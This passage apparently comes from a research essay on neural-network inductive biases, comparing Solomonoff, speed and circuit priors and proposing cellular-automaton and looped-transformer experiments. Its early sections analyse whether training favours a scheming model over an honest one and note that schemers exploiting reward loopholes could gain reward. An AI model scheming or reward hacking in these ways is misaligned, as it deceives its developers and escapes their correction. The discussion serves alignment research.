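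Researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, Bayesian learning can favour a simple policy with higher regret until it has seen enough episodes. They tested the idea on a network that moves a mouse to some cheese on a grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The network first moved up and left wherever the cheese was, and only later learned to go straight to it. Regret fell sharply at these transitions while the estimated λ rose.

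The early policy shows how a network can learn a simpler aim before the intended one, but it involves no deception. Every policy ran on the same network, so the experiment doesn't test a penalty on computation. Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely gradient descent follows their Bayesian theory.

Other researchers have used similar reasoning to predict what models will aim for. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that following human values may require many detailed rules, so a shortcut that satisfies most training examples could use fewer effective parameters. *Patterning* suggests that acquiring resources is useful in so many environments that it may be simpler to represent than the best policy for a particular task. Neither paper reports measurements of λ for a deceptive model and an honest one.

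The theory does show how to weigh simplicity against reward. Suppose a schemer needs 50 fewer parameters, each of which would add 1/2 to λ, so its λ is lower by 25. Suppose its extra reasoning also costs it some reward. If we ignore the bounded terms, Bayesian learning switches from the schemer to the honest model at the number of episodes n where

n / log n = 25 / (reward lost per episode).

| Reward the schemer loses per episode | Episodes before the honest model wins |
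|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 25,000 |
| 0.001 | About 317,000 |
| 0.0001 | About 3.8 million |
| 0 | Never |

These figures depend on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward roughly halves the number of episodes needed. But even a small difference in reward eventually outweighs a fixed advantage in simplicity. Extra computation could therefore make training disfavour schemers by lowering their reward, even if training had no separate bias towards speed. Carlsmith considers this possibility too, and notes that it depends on whether training is demanding enough to detect such small differences.

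Reward can also favour a schemer over an honest model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that models very often find ways to earn reward without doing what the developers intended, so training will probably reward some misaligned goal. If a schemer exploits such loopholes and an honest model refuses to, the schemer earns more reward, and further training strengthens its advantage.

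To use inductive bias as evidence about deception, researchers would need to know whether a deceptive model's extra reasoning takes up additional weights, whether the penalty on computation grows with the logarithm of running time or with the number of operations, and which model earns more reward and by how much. Showing only that training penalises computation would not be enough to predict deception, because a penalty of 0.0014 bits and one of 200,000 bits lead to opposite conclusions.

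## Which experiments would tell the two priors apart?

The Solomonoff prior, the speed prior and the circuit prior give different weights to functions that have a short program but take a long time to compute. A useful experiment therefore varies a task's running time while keeping its program length nearly fixed. Showing that networks favour simple functions over random ones cannot distinguish the priors, because all three favour simple functions.

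### A task that gets slower but hardly longer

Elementary cellular automata provide such tasks. Each one is a row of cells, all 0 or 1, that update simultaneously. A cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. In rule 54, for example, a cell flips if at least one neighbour is 1. The network is given a row and has to predict the row after t steps. As with the unrolled loop discussed earlier, a larger t multiplies the running time but changes only one number in the program.

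On a ring of 64 cells, one step of rule 54 needs two gates per cell, or 128 in all. It takes 17 bits to specify a gate's operation and choose its two inputs from the previous 256 values, so a circuit prior that lists every gate adds about 2,200 bits per step. The table shows roughly how much larger the penalty is for t steps than for one.

| Steps, t | Solomonoff prior | Speed prior | Circuit prior |
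|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6,500 bits |
| 16 | 4 bits | 8 bits | 33,000 bits |
| 64 | 6 bits | 12 bits | 137,000 bits |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 20 bits | 2.2 million bits |

The Solomonoff figures are upper limits, because round numbers such as 1,024 have shorter descriptions. The circuit figures assume that no shortcut exists.

The simplest experiment varies the number of steps, t, and measures how many examples a network needs to reach a fixed accuracy. Each example provides 64 output bits. A learner with the circuit prior might need about 2,100 more examples at t = 64 than at t = 1, while a learner with the Solomonoff or speed prior would need less than one more. The experiment can therefore detect a circuit prior, but it cannot realistically separate the Solomonoff prior from the speed prior, because they differ by only 6 bits at t = 64, about a tenth of the information in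 one example.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) has the same limitation. If each gate in a fully connected network uses three weights that the data determine, every step adds 192 to λ. With a million examples, penalties of 6 and 12 bits correspond to increases in λ of about 0.3 and 0.6. Even the carefully tuned estimate for a small network described earlier had an uncertainty of 2.2.

Rule 90 is a good control. It sets a cell to 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Sixteen steps of rule 90 give the same result as a single step that uses the cells 16 places away instead of the immediate neighbours, so they need no more gates than one step. If 16 steps of rule 54 are much harder for a fully connected network to learn than one step, but 16 steps of rule 90 are not, then the larger step count in the program is not the cause of the difficulty.

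### The nearest direct test

The closest experiment so far also uses rule 54. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained some transformers to predict the final row directly and others, which they call looped, to produce the intermediate rows one after another. For each model, they estimated the bits needed to describe the trained network plus the bits needed to describe the data using that network. They then looked for the smallest total at each compute budget, which covered both training and prediction.

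At small budgets, the direct models had the shorter totals. Their own descriptions at first grew longer as the budget increased, probably because the models learned more about the patterns that rule 54 produces, such as gliders, which travel along the row and collide. Beyond a certain budget, the looped models did better, and the best network's total and its own description both abruptly became shorter. Finzi and colleagues think these models had learned to apply the one-step rule repeatedly.

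A long, fast solution can therefore beat a short, slow one when computation is limited. But the researchers imposed that constraint by selecting the best model within each compute limit, so the result does not show that training itself penalises computation. The looped models also had an easier search because they learned from the intermediate rows. A direct test would be to train one architecture on final rows alone and record how the number of examples required grows with t.

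Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues suggests how to enlarge the speed prior's penalty. The network was given a row of 32 cells with h cells hidden, and had to predict the row after four steps of rule 30. A short program can do this by trying all 2^h ways to fill in the hidden cells and rejecting those that contradict the output so far. Its running time doubles with each hidden cell, so the speed prior's penalty grows by one bit per cell, while the Solomonoff prior adds only about log₂ h bits in total. The computation needed for training grew exponentially with h, but this includes both finding a solution and running it, so it does not isolate the speed prior's penalty.

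### Training on the output of random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to teach networks Solomonoff induction through their training data. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs one symbol at a time. Each output had up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17, and each network trained on about 64 million sequences.

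A network that predicted such data as well as possible would reproduce a Solomonoff prior with limits on program length and running time. The researchers could not calculate this ideal predictor's error, so they used a loose upper bound based on the program that generated each sequence, with redundant instructions removed. Every type of network had an error below this bound, although the networks never saw the programs. Larger networks generally did better than smaller ones, and errors rose with program length.

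Grau-Moya and colleagues did not study the networks' own inductive bias, as distinct from the data's bias towards short programs, but their set-up could test it. Below the 1,000-step limit, the data are not biased towards fast programs over slow ones of equal length. Researchers could therefore compare a network's errors on programs with the same length but different running times. Any extra error on the slow programs would come from the network or its training. This extra error should be at most about 10 bits if the network has a speed prior, and could be far larger if it has a circuit prior.

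Average scores would not be enough to tell the two priors apart. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor whose average loss is within η bits of the ideal. They prove that its total squared error on a process of complexity K can still exceed the ideal predictor's by about η × 2^K, up to a constant factor. For η = 0.01 and K = 20, η × 2^K is about 10,000. The average excess over all processes, weighted by the prior, is only about η.

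A network could fail badly on rare, slow programs and still have a low average error. Li and Teng also show that this problem is smaller when the test programs are common in training. If no program is more than C times as common in the test as in training, the average error is at most about log C + Cη, up to a constant factor. Researchers who want to study slow programs should therefore include many of them in the training data.

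### Looped and unlooped networks

Comparing looped and unlooped networks with the same depth and number of weights can show whether the penalty on long computations comes from storing each step separately. For example, one network could apply a single wide layer 12 times, while the other has 12 separate layers that are each about 3.5 times narrower. Researchers would increase t, the length of the computation, and measure how many examples each network needs to learn the task.

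If separate storage causes the penalty, the number of examples should grow roughly in proportion to t in the unlooped network and much more slowly in the looped one. If both networks had a Solomonoff prior, or both had a speed prior, looping should make almost no difference. The experiment could also measure the weight norm, since *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* links the smallest norm of a looped network to program length, regardless of running time.

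*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on three kinds of artificial reasoning task. The table gives the accuracy of a single layer used once, the same layer looped, and a network with a separate layer for each step.

| Task | One layer, used once | One layer, looped | Separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 32 three-digit numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 loops) | 100% (12 layers) |
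| Follow 32 links through a sequence of 256 letters | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 loops) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
| Solve symbolic arithmetic problems | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 loops) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

The looped networks matched networks with 6 to 12 times as many weights. But the layer used once may be too shallow for these tasks, and the networks with separate layers had more weights, so neither comparison keeps both depth and size fixed. The scores were also measured after training, so they don't show how many examples each network needed to reach them.

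The differences between tasks were clearer in language models. A model with four layers looped six times predicted text worse than a 24-layer model with a billion weights. It scored 6.7% on questions that test memorised facts, compared with 11.2% for the larger model. But it scored higher on simple reasoning tasks, such as following a chain of variable assignments, with 56.9% compared with 47.5%.

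The looped model has less room to memorise, which might push it towards general methods. That does not explain one result from Saunshi and colleagues, who trained the 24-layer model with a penalty that made successive blocks of four layers similar without reducing the number of weights. Its text prediction hardly changed, but its score on mathematical word problems rose from 29.3% to 36.4% and its score on the simple reasoning tasks rose to 57.2%. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the simple reasoning score fell to 42.5%, so the effect depends on the penalty's strength.

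More recent work finds a similar contrast between reasoning and memory:

- *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) compares models with equal numbers of weights and equal computation. Looping mainly helped with mathematics, while added memory helped recover performance on common-sense questions.
- *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites evidence that looping does not raise a transformer's storage capacity, which is about two bits per weight.
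- *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that looped transformers can combine longer chains of facts than they saw in training if they run for more loops. This suggests that they learned a reusable step.

These experiments support the idea that sharing weights between layers changes a network's bias. They do not distinguish the Solomonoff prior from the speed prior, because the looped and unlooped networks in the main comparisons run for the same number of layers. Saunshi and colleagues leave open why looping favours reasoning.

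### Data that fit two rules

A more sensitive experiment would train a network on examples that fit both a short, slow rule and a long, fast one. The slow rule could be the value of one cell after 64 steps of the cellular automaton rule 54. The fast rule could use a few of the input cells to look up an answer in a random table. Researchers would generate random rows and train only on those where the two rules agree, which is about half of them. They would then test the network on the other rows, where each possible answer matches exactly one rule.

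They would vary the size of the table and the number of steps, and find the point at which networks switch from one rule to the other. Suppose the fast rule runs 64 times faster. The priors predict how many bits longer it can be before the slow rule wins:

| Prior | Extra length at the switch |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior | 0 bits |
| Schmidhuber's original speed prior | 3 bits |
| Speed prior | 6 bits |
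| Circuit prior | A few thousand bits |

Nobody can determine the length of the shortest program for either rule to within 6 bits, so a single switching point would not separate the first three. Measuring how the switching point moves as t increases would be more informative, because any fixed error in the program lengths cancels out. The experiment would also need many random starts, since some networks may follow a third rule or guess on the test rows.

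Existing studies of memorisation come close to this design, since a memorised table is long and a general method is short. Several train transformers to predict the next output of a linear relationship when given example pairs of numbers from it. If the training data include only M different relationships, the network can memorise all M and identify which one applies, or it can learn ridge regression, a general method that also handles new relationships.

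In some of these experiments, networks learn the general method first and later replace it with the memorised solution. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains this with a Bayesian model. The general method is more probable early in training because it is simpler, but the memorised solution fits the training data better and becomes more probable once enough evidence has accumulated. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) gives a similar explanation in terms of loss and the LLC. As M grows, the memorised solution's advantage in loss should shrink and its LLC should rise, so the temporary general phase should appear at intermediate values of M.

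*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) disputes that two separate solutions compete. On its account, the network approaches the memorised solution throughout training. An incomplete version of that solution happens to resemble the general method, so the network generalises only while it underfits the data.

Even if two solutions compete, the result does not identify the prior, because memorising more relationships requires more stored information and more comparisons, which all three priors penalise. One finding does count against a fixed preference for short programs. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports that networks with wider feedforward layers move closer to the memorised solution. In its model, the complexity penalty falls exponentially with width. The length of each solution's program does not change with the network's width, so the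 preference must depend partly on the architecture.

### Measuring both rules at known weights

Researchers could also skip training and set the weights for both rules by hand in the same architecture. They would vary t and whether the network is looped, then estimate the LLC at each solution. The slow rule's LLC should rise with t in an unlooped network and stay almost flat in a looped one.

Measuring only the LLC would miss the kind of penalty that most resembles a speed prior. As in the earlier example of repeated multiplication, more loops can require more precise weights without changing λ. The experiment should also measure the volume of weights within a fixed tolerance, as Scherlis and Belrose do. If the volume loses one bit each time t doubles, the penalty grows as under the speed prior. If it loses thousands of bits with every added step, the penalty resembles that of the circuit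 prior.

No experiment published by December 2026 appears to compare hand-built weights for a slow rule and a fast one. The closest calculations concern other pairs of solutions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact LLCs for small quadratic networks and uses them to study grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and generalises only much later. Murfet and Troiani study λ at the code of a known program, but not at the weights of a neural network.

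### What could mislead these experiments

Researchers cannot compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but they can list all the short programs on a small enough machine. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) uses a machine with five instructions and calculates exact predictions from a prior that favours short programs. A program with one instruction has 32 times the weight of a program with three. Each program also has a definite halting time, so researchers could select programs of equal length that take different times to run.

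On small machines, however, the two priors can be hard to tell apart. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) compares a Solomonoff-style prior with a speed prior on several simple systems, one of which involved running about 2.3 billion programs for up to 100,000 steps each. The speed prior's bias against long running times was weaker than in theory. The two priors were especially close for rule 110, a cellular automaton in which no program finishes very quickly.

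Comparing many values of t also helps with Sterkenburg's objection about the choice of language, because adding the same number of bits to every program in the family would not change how fast the penalty grows with t.

**Biased LLC estimates.** Lau and colleagues define their LLC estimate at a local minimum of the loss, and hand-built weights may not be at one. If the labels are exact, a network that outputs probabilities can usually lower its loss further by becoming more confident. The sampler then finds better weights nearby, and the estimate is too low or even negative. Randomly changing a known fraction of the labels solves this, because the best probabilities are then strictly between 0 and 1 and finite weights can produce them. Researchers should also test the sampler on a similar network with a known λ.

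Because the constants in the penalties are unknown, researchers need to test a wide range of t to distinguish logarithmic growth from growth in proportion to t. As noted earlier, a looped network with 20 sensitive weights could have a logarithmic penalty 20 times as large as the speed prior's. At t = 64, that penalty would total 120 bits, which could look like a mild circuit penalty if researchers tested no other value.

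**Rules that training may fail to learn.** Repeated steps of a cellular automaton can scramble the input until no single input cell correlates much with the output. Gradient descent may then fail for the same reason it fails on parity, even if the function has a large share of weight space. This failure would look like a penalty on running time, because tasks that take more steps also scramble the input more.

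Researchers can separate the two causes by changing one at a time. As with the running parities earlier, adding the intermediate rows to the training data would make only the search easier. If that removes the difficulty, search time was probably the cause. The opposite check uses tasks that are fast to compute but hard to learn. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator has a short, fast program, yet cryptographers believe that no efficient learner without the secret key can tell its output from random bits. A network's failure to predict that output would therefore not be evidence of a speed prior.
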